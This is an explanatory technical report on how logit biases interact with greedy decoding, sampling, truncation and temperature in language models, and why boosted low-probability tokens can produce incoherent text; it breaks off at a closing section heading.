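# Logit-Bias Steering under Sampling: How Boosted Low-Probability Tokens Get Selected

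## What does steering by a logit bias change in a language model's output?

A language model generates text one token at a time, scoring every possible next token at each step. A logit bias is a number that a developer adds to some of those scores before a program picks the next token. This changes the text without retraining the model or requiring a different prompt. Developers have used such biases to keep a word out of a reply, shift a text towards a given reading level or degree of politeness, and shorten a model's answers.

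### From scores to probabilities

The candidates are tokens: whole words, pieces of words, punctuation marks. A model's vocabulary holds tens of thousands of them or more. For each one the model computes a raw score, the logit, from the text so far. A logit can be any number, positive or negative, so it is not yet a probability. The softmax function makes the conversion:

p(v) = exp(z(v)) / Σ exp(z(u))

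Here z(v) is the logit of token v, and the sum runs over every token u in the vocabulary. The exponential makes each value positive, and the division makes the values add up to 1. For example, if a vocabulary has three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0, their exponentials are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1. These add up to about 11.11, so the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A softmax never gives a token a probability of exactly zero, however low its logit.

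A language model outputs a probability for every possible next token, and picking one is a separate step with its own rules. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, therefore warns against the common phrase "predict the next best word". He compares picking a token at random to throwing a dart at a line segment cut into pieces, each as long as one token's probability. The dart hits the most probable token's piece most often, but not always.

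### Picking a token

The decoding method is the rule for picking the next token. Greedy decoding always picks the token with the highest probability, while sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities. The temperature, T, divides all the logits before the softmax. A value above 1 flattens the distribution and a value below 1 sharpens it. As T approaches zero, sampling becomes greedy decoding.

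Other rules use truncation, which removes the low-probability tokens before the draw and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. Top-k keeps the k most probable tokens. Top-p, or nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities together reach a threshold p, so the number of tokens kept changes from step to step. Min-p keeps every token whose probability is at least a set fraction of the top token's.

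Beam search keeps a fixed number of partial texts, extends each by one token, and retains those with the highest overall probability, rather than considering only the next token's probability. In *Beyond Tokens*, a survey of decoding methods, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) find it well suited to translation and summarization, where the length of the output is fairly predictable, and less so to stories or dialogue.

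Applied to the toy vocabulary, the one-step rules give each token these chances of selection:

| Decoding method | First token | Second token | Third token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Sampling, T = 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Sampling, T = 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Sampling, T = 2 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| Top-k, k = 2 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0 |
| Top-p, p = 0.9 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0 |
| Min-p, fraction 0.1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |

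Temperature changes the third token's share greatly but never brings it to zero, so practitioners almost always pair it with top-k or top-p, Aboulalaâ writes. Top-k has a weakness too, because k stays fixed while the shape of the distribution changes. A k of 50 admits 49 poor candidates after "The capital of France is", where one token holds nearly all the probability, yet it may exclude good openings after "The story begins with".

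### Adding the bias

Adding 1 to the third token's logit makes the logits 2, 1 and 1, and the probabilities 0.58, 0.21 and 0.21. The third token's probability more than doubles. The other two probabilities each fall by about 13 percent, so the ratio between them stays the same.

Adding a bias δ to a token's logit multiplies the exponential of that logit by e^δ, which multiplies the token's odds against any token without a bias by the same factor. A bias of 1 multiplies these odds by about 2.7, a bias of 5 by about 148, and a bias of 10 by about 22,000.

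Suppose instead that a developer adds 1 to all three logits, which makes them 3, 2 and 1. Every exponential grows by the factor e, the sum below the line grows by the same factor, and the two cancel:

exp(z(v) + c) / Σ exp(z(u) + c) = e^c · exp(z(v)) / (e^c · Σ exp(z(u))) = p(v)

Adding the same bias to every token leaves the probabilities at 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, because only the differences between the biases affect them. Adding 1 to the third token therefore has the same effect as subtracting 1 from the first and second. This also means a token can gain probability without a positive bias. If one token loses 3 and every other token loses 5, the first gains 2 relative to the rest, so it counts as a boosted token here.

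### Where the numbers come from

In the simplest case, a person chooses the bias values. OpenAI's help page *Using logit bias to alter token probability with the OpenAI API* explains how a developer can send a list of tokens with a request to the model and give each token a value between −100 and 100. OpenAI's documentation page for Java programmers, *Class ChatCompletionCreateParams.LogitBias*, specifies that these values are added to the logits before sampling and that their exact effect differs between models.

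One example on the help page uses a bias of −100 to ban a token. The prompt "Once upon a" nearly always leads to " time", but with that token banned, the continuation becomes "midnight dreary, while I pondered, weak and weary". The developer has to ban both " time" and "time", because the vocabulary treats the word with a leading space as a separate token. Banning a token also raises the probability of every other token. If " time" held 95 percent of the probability (a figure chosen for illustration), removing it would multiply the probability of every other token by 20, including tokens that make no sense in context.

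The page also describes trying to make the word "microwave" appear in text for a recipe site. A bias of 1 often had no visible effect, and 10 produced the word too often, so OpenAI settled on 5. Biases of 1, 5 and 10 multiply a token's odds by 2.7, 148 and 22,000, which partly explains why the usable range was so narrow. This kind of bias applies with the same strength at every step, whether or not "microwave" fits at that point in the sentence.

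Some commercial models do not accept such a list. In July 2025, Microsoft, which resells OpenAI's models through Azure, listed logit bias, temperature and top-p as unsupported for reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, a reference page for programmers, still warned in October 2026 that parameter support differs by model, particularly among the newer reasoning models.

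Word counts can be used instead of judgement to choose which tokens to boost. An, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Language Models Before They Speak*, start from labelled texts, such as articles at elementary, intermediate and advanced reading levels. They score each token by computing the logarithm of its odds of appearing in the wanted class and subtracting the same quantity for the other classes. They then divide by an estimate of the statistical error, so that a rare word does not score highly by chance. At each generation step, they take the tokens that the base model (the model without the bias) ranks highest and add a constant δ to the logits of those with the best scores. On the reading-level task, a δ of 1.5 worked best. The scores and δ stay fixed, but the preceding text determines which tokens are candidates, so the method falls somewhere between a fixed bias and one that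 depends on context.

A bias can also come from two additional models. DExperts, one of the methods that Wang and colleagues survey, uses an "expert" trained on the wanted kind of text and an "anti-expert" trained on the unwanted kind. At each step, the program subtracts the anti-expert's logits from the expert's, multiplies the result by a strength α, and adds it to the base model's logits. Suppose the expert's logit for "kind" is 2 points above its logit for "nasty", while the anti-expert's is 1 point below. With α at 1, "kind" gains 3 points on "nasty", and its odds relative to "nasty" rise about twentyfold. Both models' logits depend on the text so far, so the bias is recomputed at every step, which requires running the two extra models alongside the base model.

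Rewards are the fourth source. In *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias*, Cohen, Samanta and colleagues (2026) had a model answer many questions, scored the answers, and used the scores to estimate one number for each token in the vocabulary. The resulting list is fixed, like a bias set by hand, but it covers the whole vocabulary.

### What perplexity measures, and what it misses

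To check whether steered text is still good, researchers usually measure its perplexity. They run the finished text through a model, often a different one from the model that generated it, and record the probability it assigns to each token given the preceding tokens. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative logarithm of those probabilities. If every token had a probability of one quarter, the perplexity would be 4, as if the scoring model had four equally likely options at every step. A lower perplexity means the text is more predictable to the scoring model.

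A logit bias tends to raise perplexity whether or not it harms the text. *Look It Up* (2026) reports a test of a watermark, a hidden statistical signature that a program writes into text using a logit bias. Across about 7,000 generations of 200 tokens in each condition, the median perplexity was 4.22 without the watermark and 9.58 with it. The paper treats the rise as expected, since the bias is meant to push the generator away from its most probable tokens. It includes perplexity only because doing so is customary in the field, and it cites earlier work that found the measure unreliable, especially on short texts.

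Low perplexity doesn't guarantee good prose either, because repetitive text is easy to predict. If a model gives each word of a loop a probability of 0.9, the perplexity is about 1.1, far lower than that of human writing. *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) reports that ordinary web text scores 25.4 under GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, while highly repetitive text scores far lower and near-random text far higher. Good text therefore falls between these extremes, and a drop in perplexity can mean that the text has become repetitive.

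Researchers have tried to close this gap by also reporting unigram entropy, which measures how varied the words are and so exposes loops. *Generative Frontiers* (2026) credits it with catching the extreme cases. But in *Hacking Generative Perplexity*, Franca and Tong (2026) built four text generators that involve no training and whose output is incoherent by construction. On two standard collections of text, these generators matched or beat trained models on perplexity, and their unigram entropy showed no sign of a collapse into repetition.

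Perplexity has a further problem as a measure of logit-bias steering. Because it averages over tokens, a single absurd token hardly changes it unless the text that follows also goes wrong, even though that token can ruin a paragraph for a human reader. Suppose the scoring model gives 99 tokens in a 100-token text a probability of one half each, and gives the remaining, absurd token a probability of one in a million. The text's perplexity is about 2.28, compared with 2 without the absurd token.

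The results of An and colleagues show how hard perplexity can be to interpret. They compared their steering method with plain prompting on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from Meta, using another language model to judge accuracy. Steering raised accuracy from 37 to 85 percent for reading level and from 57 to 77 percent for politeness. Perplexity fell from 11.99 to 8.88 for reading level and rose from 18.58 to 25.92 for politeness, but neither change is enough to determine whether the text reads well.

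### One bias, several decoding methods

Temperature also shifts perplexity, so it is risky to compare steered texts from different decoding methods. The same caution applies to the size of the bias, which is chosen under particular conditions. OpenAI advises using 5 for "microwave" but doesn't specify a temperature. An and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.8 with a top-p of 0.95. Cohen and colleagues estimated their list from sampled answers, then tested it under greedy decoding.

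A logit bias changes the softmax probabilities in the same way under greedy decoding, sampling and truncation. In the toy vocabulary, a bias of 1 on the third token raises its probability from 0.09 to 0.21 before any decoding method is applied. Greedy decoding then picks the most probable token, sampling draws each token according to its probability, and truncation keeps only the tokens that clear a threshold. A bias chosen under one method may therefore behave differently under another.

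## Why can sampling select a boosted token that greedy decoding would never pick?

Greedy decoding picks the token with the highest score. Under sampling, the chance of drawing a boosted token depends on the combined probability of all the boosted tokens, which can be large even when each one is far less likely than the top token. The same bias can therefore leave greedy output unchanged and still put an unsuitable token into most sampled texts.

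### How a bias changes a group's total probability

Suppose a developer adds the same bias δ to every token in a group, and the group's total probability before the bias is s. Let G be the sum of the exponentials of the group's logits and R the same sum for all other tokens, so that s = G / (G + R). The bias multiplies every exponential in the group by e^δ and leaves R alone. The new total is G·e^δ / (G·e^δ + R), and dividing above and below the line by G + R gives

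s′ = s·e^δ / (1 − s + s·e^δ)

*Beyond Heuristic Tuning* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) proves the same result for a watermark that picks a random "green" part of the vocabulary at each step and adds δ to its logits. The calculation doesn't require logits. An algorithm in *A Unified Framework for LLM Watermarks* (2026) multiplies each token's probability by an exponential factor that depends on the token's score, then rescales the results so they add up to 1.

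The formula contains only the group's total, not the number of tokens in it. One token with a probability of 0.001 and a thousand tokens with a millionth each gain exactly the same amount from the same bias. When s is small, the new total is close to s·e^δ, so the group receives nearly the full multiplication. The increase is

s′ − s = s(1 − s)(e^δ − 1) / (1 − s + s·e^δ)

For a positive δ, this is zero only if s is 0 or 1. Softmax probabilities are never exactly zero, so any positive bias makes the group more likely under plain sampling.

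If one token holds practically all the probability, a moderate bias barely changes the chance of sampling any other token. Ye (2026) faces this problem in *Prevalence Bounds for Edited Watermarked Text* when estimating what share of a collection of documents came from a watermarked model. The estimate requires an assumed limit on the model's confidence, because a step with only one possible token carries no trace of the watermark.

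*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment that gives a rough check on the formula. The researchers made half the vocabulary green, set δ to 2, and sampled 200-token texts from OPT-1.3B, a small open model. If the green tokens had held half the probability at every step, the formula would predict a green share of 0.88, or about 176 tokens per text. The actual average was 159.5, compared with about 100 expected without a watermark.

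The shortfall makes sense because s differs from step to step. After "Barack", nearly all the probability may be on "Obama", which makes s close to 1 if "Obama" is green and close to 0 if it isn't. The bias changes little in either case, so putting the average s into the formula overstates the average effect. Wang, He and colleagues use this shortcut and report a close match on the models they tested. The error may therefore often be small, but it grows with the number of steps at which the model is nearly certain.

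### The greedy threshold

Under greedy decoding, a boosted token has to overtake the top token by itself. It wins only if its logit plus δ exceeds the top token's logit, which means that

δ > z(top) − z(v) = ln( p(top) / p(v) )

Under greedy decoding, a bias smaller than the gap between the top token's logit and the boosted token's has no effect on the choice. Kirchenbauer and colleagues use this comparison in one version of their watermark, which boosts "green" tokens by a bias δ. The program checks tokens in descending order of logit until it finds a green one. If the next candidate's logit is more than δ below the top token's, the program stops and selects the top token.

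An invented example shows how far apart the two decoding methods can be. At some step, the top token has a probability of 0.6 and a second suitable token has 0.399. A thousand unsuitable tokens share the remaining 0.001, a millionth each. A developer has boosted all thousand, perhaps because they suit other sentences. The following figures are illustrative arithmetic, and the last column assumes that the group has the same probability at every step:

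| Bias δ | Chance of an unsuitable token at one step | Chance of at least one in 200 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0010 | 18% |
| 1 | 0.0027 | 42% |
| 2 | 0.0073 | 77% |
| 3 | 0.020 | 98% |
| 5 | 0.13 | over 99.9% |
| 10 | 0.96 | over 99.9% |

Greedy decoding picks the top token in every row. It would pick one of the thousand unsuitable tokens only if δ exceeded ln(0.6 / 0.000001), which is about 13.3. At a δ of 10, sampling draws an unsuitable token 96 percent of the time, even though each one has a probability of only about 0.001. Greedy decoding still picks the top token, which has a probability of 0.026.

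The Gumbel-max trick, a standard way of sampling tokens, helps explain the difference. As Aboulalaâ describes it, the program adds an independent random number to each logit and picks the token with the largest sum. When the random numbers come from the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail on the high side, this method selects each token with exactly its assigned probability. Greedy decoding picks the token with the largest logit without adding random numbers.

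A single token 13.3 points below the top will almost never get enough noise to be selected. But among a thousand such tokens, the highest noisy score behaves like the score of a single token whose logit is ln(1,000), or about 6.9 points, higher. The group is therefore about as likely to be selected as one token 6.4 points below the top. Adding a bias of 2 to every token in the group reduces that gap to 4.4 points, but each token is still 11.3 points below the top, too far for greedy decoding to pick it.

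A δ of 2 is realistic. When An and colleagues varied the bias on their reading-level task, accuracy was only 65 percent at 1.0, well below its peak at 1.5, and it fell again at 2.0 and 2.5. They attribute the fall to a bias strong enough to push the sampler towards tokens that fit the context less well. They boosted only tokens among the model's 100 most probable candidates, so the fall didn't come from drawing tokens in the far tail. The accuracy results are indirect evidence, since a judge classified whole texts and the results don't show which tokens the sampler drew.

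The learned list of biases that Cohen and colleagues tested is closer to the invented example. They found that it promotes some rare tokens with no useful connection to the task. These tokens appear in too few of the sampled answers for their biases to be estimated reliably. Cohen and colleagues say these mistaken biases often have no effect in practice, because the base model gives the tokens negligible probability in mathematical text.

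The tests used greedy decoding, where a mistaken bias changes the output only if it raises a token's logit above all the others. Under sampling, each wrongly promoted token would have a small chance of being selected, and those chances would add up. The total might still be very small, depending on how many such tokens there are and how large their biases are, but finding no errors under greedy decoding doesn't show that it is.

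### Small chances over many steps

The last column of the table comes from a second formula. If the group has probability s′ at every step, the chance of drawing at least one of its tokens in a text of n tokens is

1 − (1 − s′)^n

A δ of 2 raises the chance of sampling an unsuitable token at a single step only from 0.001 to 0.0073, but over 200 tokens it raises the chance of sampling at least one from about 18 percent to about 77 percent. Half of all texts would contain one within the first 94 tokens, compared with 693 tokens without the bias.

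Text length therefore matters as much as the bias when a developer tests a setting. In the same illustrative example, a 20-token reply would contain at least one unsuitable token about 14 percent of the time, so a few short trials could easily contain none. A 1,000-token text would contain at least one 99.9 percent of the time.

A constant s′ is a simplification, because a real model's probabilities change with every token. The simplification matters less here because the chance of avoiding the group entirely depends only on texts that have avoided it so far. The 77 percent stays the same whether the model recovers or gets worse after its first unsuitable token.

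The number of unsuitable tokens in a text is harder to predict. At a constant probability of 0.0073 per token, the average would be about 1.5 per 200 tokens, but one bad token can make others more likely. Wang, He and colleagues have the same problem when they count green tokens, because each token influences the ones after it. They assume this influence fades at a steady rate and add a constant to their formula to account for the extra variation it causes.

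Even without a logit bias, sampling can draw poor tokens. Aboulalaâ says the tail of unlikely tokens typically has a combined probability of a few percent, and his example uses 3 percent. Over 500 tokens, the chance of never drawing from such a tail is about one in four million. His reason for truncation is that a single implausible token can derail the rest of the text, because the model continues from it. Adding a bias of 2 to every token in that tail would raise its share from 3 percent to nearly 19 percent at each step.

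Penalizing a likely token, like banning one, can have a similar effect. Suppose the developer in the invented example leaves the thousand tokens alone and subtracts 2 from the top token's logit, perhaps because the word appears too often. The top token's probability falls from 0.6 to 0.17, and every other token's roughly doubles. The unsuitable group's probability rises from 0.001 to 0.0021, and the chance of drawing from it within 200 tokens rises from 18 to 34 percent. Greedy decoding would pick the second suitable token instead.

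### When greedy decoding reacts more strongly

So far sampling looks like the less reliable method, but the comparison reverses when the boosted token is already a close competitor. Take another invented step, at which two good tokens have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3 and the developer boosts the second. The gap between their logits is ln(0.5 / 0.3), or about 0.51. These are the illustrative chances of selecting the second token:

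| Bias δ | Greedy decoding | Sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 41% |
| 0.6 | 100% | 44% |
| 1 | 100% | 54% |

Raising the bias from 0.5 to 0.6 changes the boosted word's share of samples by less than three percentage points. A developer tuning the bias under greedy decoding, however, would see no effect at 0.5 and the boosted word every time at 0.6.

The switch can repeat wherever the model faces a similar choice. If a text contained 50 steps like this one, greedy decoding would never pick the token without the bias, but would pick it all 50 times with a δ of 0.6. Sampling would pick it about 15 times without the bias and about 22 times with it. This difference matters most for a word that is welcome once or twice but not in every sentence.

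The generated text can then strengthen the effect of the bias. Aboulalaâ notes that greedy decoding tends to fall into loops because choosing a probable token changes the context to favour the same choice again. A bias that changes the first choice could start such a loop, and the repeated token might soon be the most probable even without the bias. Sampling can also fall into repetition, but at each step it has some chance of drawing a different token and leaving the loop.

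Whether greedy decoding or sampling is more sensitive to a bias depends on how far the boosted token is below the top one. With greedy decoding, a small boost has no effect on a token far below the top, but can make a token just below it the choice every time. With sampling, the boost raises each token's odds in proportion to their original value. A good alternative therefore becomes more likely without always replacing the top token, but sampling is also more likely to select one of a large group of boosted bad tokens.

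### How temperature changes the effect of a bias

Temperature on its own never changes the greedy choice, because dividing every logit by the same positive number leaves the highest one highest. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) likewise notes that temperature scaling doesn't change the accuracy of classifiers, which are models that assign an input to one of several categories. With a bias, the greedy choice can depend on whether the program adds the bias before or after dividing by the temperature.

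Suppose a token's logit is 6 below the top token's and the developer gives it a bias of 3. If the program adds the bias first, the remaining gap of 3 is divided by T, and the token's odds against the top token are e^(−3/T). If the program divides first, the gap becomes 6/T, the bias then removes a full 3 points, and the odds are e^(−6/T + 3). In illustrative figures:

| Temperature T | Odds without bias | Bias added before temperature | Bias added after temperature |
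|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 to 163,000 | 1 to 403 | 1 to 8,100 |
| 1 | 1 to 403 | 1 to 20 | 1 to 20 |
| 1.5 | 1 to 55 | 1 to 7.4 | 1 to 2.7 |

Adding the bias before dividing by the temperature gives the same result as adding it afterwards only when the temperature is 1. Above 1, the division shrinks both the differences between the model's own logits and any bias already added, so at a temperature of 1.5 a bias of 3 becomes 2. A bias added after the division keeps its full size while those differences shrink, which makes this order riskier at high temperatures. Below 1, adding the bias first has the stronger effect.

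If the bias is added after temperature scaling, the temperature can change which token is most probable. In this example, a temperature of 2 reduces the gap of 6 to 3, which the bias exactly cancels, and above 2 the boosted token becomes the most probable. If the bias is added before scaling, the boosted token remains less probable at every temperature, because dividing the remaining gap of 3 by the temperature never changes its sign.

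For a large group of unlikely tokens, the temperature can matter more than whether the program adds the bias before or after applying it. In the earlier example with a thousand unsuitable tokens, raising the temperature to 1.5 increases the group's probability from 0.001 to 0.074 without any bias. Adding a bias of 2 increases the probability to 0.23 if the program adds it before applying the temperature, and to 0.37 if it does so after. At 1.2, which Aboulalaâ gives as an example of a higher temperature, the same bias produces probabilities of 0.045 and 0.062. At 0.5, the group's probability stays below one in a million in either order. A developer who tunes a bias at a low temperature could therefore miss a problem that becomes severe at a higher one.

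Published descriptions don't always make clear which order a program uses. Aboulalaâ gives the conventional order as temperature, then top-k, then top-p, but doesn't say where a logit bias fits. OpenAI's documentation says the bias is added before sampling, which is compatible with either order.

An and colleagues' formula adds δ to the logits and applies the softmax, but doesn't show where their temperature of 0.8 enters. If they applied the temperature after adding the bias, their best bias of 1.5 would act as 1.875 in the final probabilities, rather than the 1.5 it would be if they applied the temperature first. That difference of 0.375 is most of the 0.5 step between the settings they tested, so someone who copied the number into a program with the other order could get noticeably different steering.

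## Why do unlikely tokens so often lead to incoherent text?

When sampling draws a boosted token from the tail, the token may be wrong in its context, and it may also make the model's later predictions worse. Published experiments clearly show that low-ranked tokens are often wrong, but their results differ on how much these tokens harm the text that follows.

### Why low probabilities are unreliable

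During training, a model predicts each token of a human-written text. Its penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave that token. The penalty is about 4.6 for a probability of one in a hundred and about 13.8 for one in a million, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. The model can avoid very large penalties by giving every token a little probability, even if most of the tokens make no sense.

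Training data also contains little evidence about rare continuations. If a word follows a phrase one time in a million, the data must contain about a million occurrences of the phrase to include one example on average, and most phrases appear far less often than that. A model has to generalize from similar contexts instead.

Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) made the tail of low-probability tokens a central concern of decoding research with *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*. They generated 5,000 passages with GPT-2 Large and found that sampling from the full distribution produced incoherent text with higher perplexity than human writing. They blamed an "unreliable tail" of tens of thousands of tokens that are individually unlikely but together have too much probability. They proposed nucleus (top-p) sampling as a remedy.

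Three years later, Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022), in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*, expressed the same idea as a formula:

p(v) = λ·p\*(v) + (1 − λ)·q(v)

Here p\* is the true distribution of the language, q is a nearly uniform distribution over the whole vocabulary, and λ is close to 1. For example, if λ were 0.97 and the vocabulary had 50,000 tokens, an absurd token would get a probability of about 0.0000006, but the uniform part would get 3 percent in total. Truncation is meant to remove that part, which is why Hewitt and colleagues call it desmoothing. They present the formula as an idealization. If it is roughly right, a suitable rare word and an absurd one can have almost the same probability, and adding the same bias to both multiplies their odds by the same factor.

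The output layer also adds errors. A model condenses the text so far into a list of d numbers, the hidden state, and multiplies it by a fixed matrix to get one logit per token. Since d is much smaller than the vocabulary, the model can't produce every possible distribution, a limit called the softmax bottleneck. *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Finlayson, Hewitt and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a toy model whose hidden state is a single number h and whose three tokens have logits of 0.55h, 0.71h and 0.29h. The first token's logit always lies between the other two, so no value of h makes it the most probable, and its probability never exceeds about 0.34. Wherever that token is the only correct continuation, the toy model has to give most of the probability to wrong ones. Real models are far less restricted, but Finlayson and colleagues share an earlier hypothesis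 that language needs more dimensions than the output layer has.

They also proved when a cutoff removes every impossible token. Suppose the model never gives a token less than a fraction r of its true probability. All tokens other than v then have a combined probability of at least r(1 − p\*(v)), which leaves at most this much for v:

p(v) ≤ 1 − r(1 − p\*(v)) ≤ p\*(v) + (1 − r)

An impossible token has a p\* of zero, so the model can't give it a probability above 1 − r, and a cutoff at that level removes it. This guarantee requires a very accurate model. For the theorem to cover the cutoff of 0.0003 that Hewitt and colleagues mention as an example, the model could not understate any token's probability by more than 0.03 percent. The proof shows how a cutoff can work, but not that the usual cutoffs are safe. And if the model ranks a bad token above a good one, any cutoff that removes the bad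 token also removes the good one.

### How often a low-ranked token is wrong

In *Sample Smart, Not Hard*, Li, Su and colleagues (2025) measured how quickly tokens get worse further down the ranking. They gave models the correct solutions to reasoning problems and recorded where each correct token ranked. When the top token had a probability above 0.8, it was correct 90.7 percent of the time, and the second token was correct 3.9 percent of the time. These figures exaggerate the drop, because any token that differs from the reference solution counts as an error, even a harmless synonym.

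They also tested removing unlikely tokens. A small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, answered each question 32 times at a temperature of 1, and they scored its most common answer. Removing every token with a probability below 0.05 raised accuracy from 38.6 to 46.7 percent on grade-school mathematics and from 16.2 to 31.6 percent on a set of difficult reasoning tasks. On a third test, which covers many academic subjects, accuracy rose by only one percentage point.

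Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling More, Getting Less*, studied 14 language models with a method better suited to open-ended writing, which has no single correct token. For stories, jokes, poems and similar requests, their program forced one candidate token after a fixed opening and completed the text greedily. A judge model, Qwen3.5-35B, then scored the grammar, meaning and overall quality of the result from 1 to 10, with 9 as the threshold for a valid token. These are some of the results for the token after "In" at the start of a story, which Qwen3.5-35B also wrote:

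| Rank of forced token | Opening | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | In 2045 | 10 |
| 43 | Inedible | 8 |
| 201 | In Obsidian City | 10 |
| 208 | Ineeded | 7 |
| 507 | Inebriated | 10 |
| 10,002 | In Eco-Station 42 | 10 |
| 23,606 | In gone | 7 |
| 35,007 | In Darth Vader's castle | 10 |

Valid and invalid tokens alternate far into the tail. Banayeeanzade and colleagues measured this with precision, the share of tokens kept by a cutoff that are valid, and recall, the share of valid continuations that remain reachable. As they moved the cutoff from the first token to rank 80,000 in a story, precision dropped sharply near the start, while recall kept rising slowly even at very high ranks. No cutoff could therefore keep most of the valid tokens without admitting many invalid ones.

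Forcing two or three tokens in a row instead of one made the trade-off worse. Larger models did somewhat better overall, but in a comparison of nine model sizes, recall at 80 percent precision stayed low.

The labels are approximate, and any single row in the table could be wrong. On 100 texts rated by three of the researchers, the judge's labels matched the human verdict about 81 percent of the time. Greedy completion could also bias the results, since a token that leads to a bad greedy text might lead to a good sampled one. To check this, the researchers sampled ten continuations per token, and the precision and recall curves barely changed. That check matters more for this report's question than the judge's error rate, because it suggests that a token's validity doesn't depend much on how the program writes the rest of the text.

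A model's token rankings can be much better when a question has a fixed set of answers. When asked to name a random US state, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct ranked every valid token above every invalid one. But raising the temperature still moved a large share of the probability to invalid answers before the states became equally likely.

The tail's total probability may be roughly right even though its order is poor. Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *The Truncation Blind Spot*, ran human-written fiction, news and encyclopedia articles through five open models and counted how often the writer's actual token fell outside common cutoffs:

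| Cutoff | Model's probability for the excluded tokens | Human tokens excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Top-k, k = 10 | 18% | 18.8% |
| Top-k, k = 50 | 8% | 8.1% |
| Top-p, p = 0.9 | 8% | 8.8% |
| Top-p, p = 0.95 | 4% | 4.7% |
| Minimum probability 0.0003 | 4% | 4.2% |

People choose from the tail about as often as the models predict, which counts against the claim that the tail has too much probability overall. If the tail were mostly noise, people would choose from it much less often. Garcés Arias and colleagues caution that a match on average doesn't rule out errors. A model could give the tail too much probability after "The capital of France is" and too little at the start of a story. It could also favour the wrong tokens within the tail. A writer picks a rare word that fits, while a sampler uses probabilities that barely separate good tokens from bad ones.

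A logit bias can upset this rough match. Adding a bias of 2 to the words in an 8 percent tail would make sampling choose them nearly five times as often as people do.

### What an odd token does to later predictions

After the program picks a token, it adds that token to the text, and the model computes the next set of logits from the extended text. The model has no record of how unlikely the token was and processes it like any other. Probability shifts toward tokens that fit the unlikely one and away from tokens that fit only the original sentence. The program picks the next token from this altered distribution, and each later choice depends on all the earlier ones.

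Hewitt and colleagues illustrate the worst case with a 5-gram model, which predicts each word from the previous four by counting how often they occurred together. They smoothed it by giving every word a little probability. When sampling draws a word that never followed the previous four in the training data, the next four-word context is also absent from that data. The model then has no counts to use, so it picks the following word almost at random, and the text turns into a string of unrelated words.

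A neural model can generalize to word sequences that weren't in its training data, so it doesn't have to fail this way. Researchers still feared a gradual version of the same failure, which they call exposure bias. During training, the model's context contains only human text, but during generation it also contains the model's own output, including any errors. Holtzman and colleagues similarly argued that their sampled text had high perplexity because unlikely tokens create a context that makes it hard for the model to return to normal text.

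He, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, measured the effect and found it small. They trained a model on Wikipedia articles and had it continue either human text or its own sampled text. The continuations of human text scored only about 1 percent better on an automatic quality measure, and the gap didn't grow as the preceding text became longer. Human raters also found little difference, scoring the continuations 3.61 out of 5 after 60 tokens of human text and 3.59 after 60 tokens of the model's own text.

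Deliberately corrupting the preceding text had a larger effect. Replacing 30 percent of its tokens with random ones reduced quality by about 10 percent. Shuffling the words also reduced quality, but the loss shrank as the model continued writing. He and colleagues call this self-recovery.

A model can recover fluency without recovering the sense. After a random sequence of words, their model wrote about a politician who had died of "mild cancer of the left foot". In a separate test, they trained one model to imitate another, so they knew the correct probabilities exactly. After shuffled text, the imitator's error in predicting the next word was almost 1.9 times as large as after intact text, even though its continuations in the main experiment had lost only 6 to 10 percent in quality.

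These results are compatible with the finding that sampling from the full distribution produces poor text. He et al. sampled from the full distribution after both kinds of context, so all their continuations could contain new tail tokens. Their comparison therefore isolates the harm caused by the earlier text, and that harm was small. This suggests that much of the incoherence in sampled text comes from drawing bad tokens repeatedly, rather than from one bad token making everything after it incoherent. However, the models were small and each continuation was only 20 tokens long.

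The stories in the token-validity study fit this interpretation. After the broken opening "In gone", one story continues as an ordinary whimsical tale, with a clock striking thirteen and a moon made of cheese. "Ineeded" leads to a complete, grammatical sentence. In both cases the program forced a single bad token and then decoded greedily, so the model could recover without further interference.

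Language models can recover from errors in their working on mathematical problems, but they often fail to. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025), researchers let a model write the first 100 tokens of a solution, had another model plant an error such as a misplaced decimal point, and asked the first model to continue. Models sometimes corrected the error without being prompted to. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that reasoning models often reach the right answer after an error appears in their working. But in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026), four open models solved fewer than 40 percent of such problems even when the researchers showed them where the error was.

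*Spontaneous Context Restoration* (Garg and Beck, 2026) studied the internal activity of models with 1 to 32 billion parameters as they processed deleted, replaced or misspelled input. Early layers showed signs of repair at the damaged words, and later layers passed the effects on to the rest of the text. A simple classifier could partly predict whether the model would fail from the first layers' activity alone, scoring 0.78 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Whether a model recovers therefore depends partly on the damage.

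None of these experiments used a logit bias, and most of them damaged the text only once. A bias keeps acting on later tokens, where the model might otherwise recover. The closest comparison is the text with 30 percent random tokens, where He and colleagues did find a clear loss.

Repeating an odd phrase can make recovery even harder. Holtzman and colleagues found that each time a phrase appears, it becomes more likely to appear again, which leads to repetitive loops. This happens even with most phrases made of randomly chosen words.

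### What removing the tail costs

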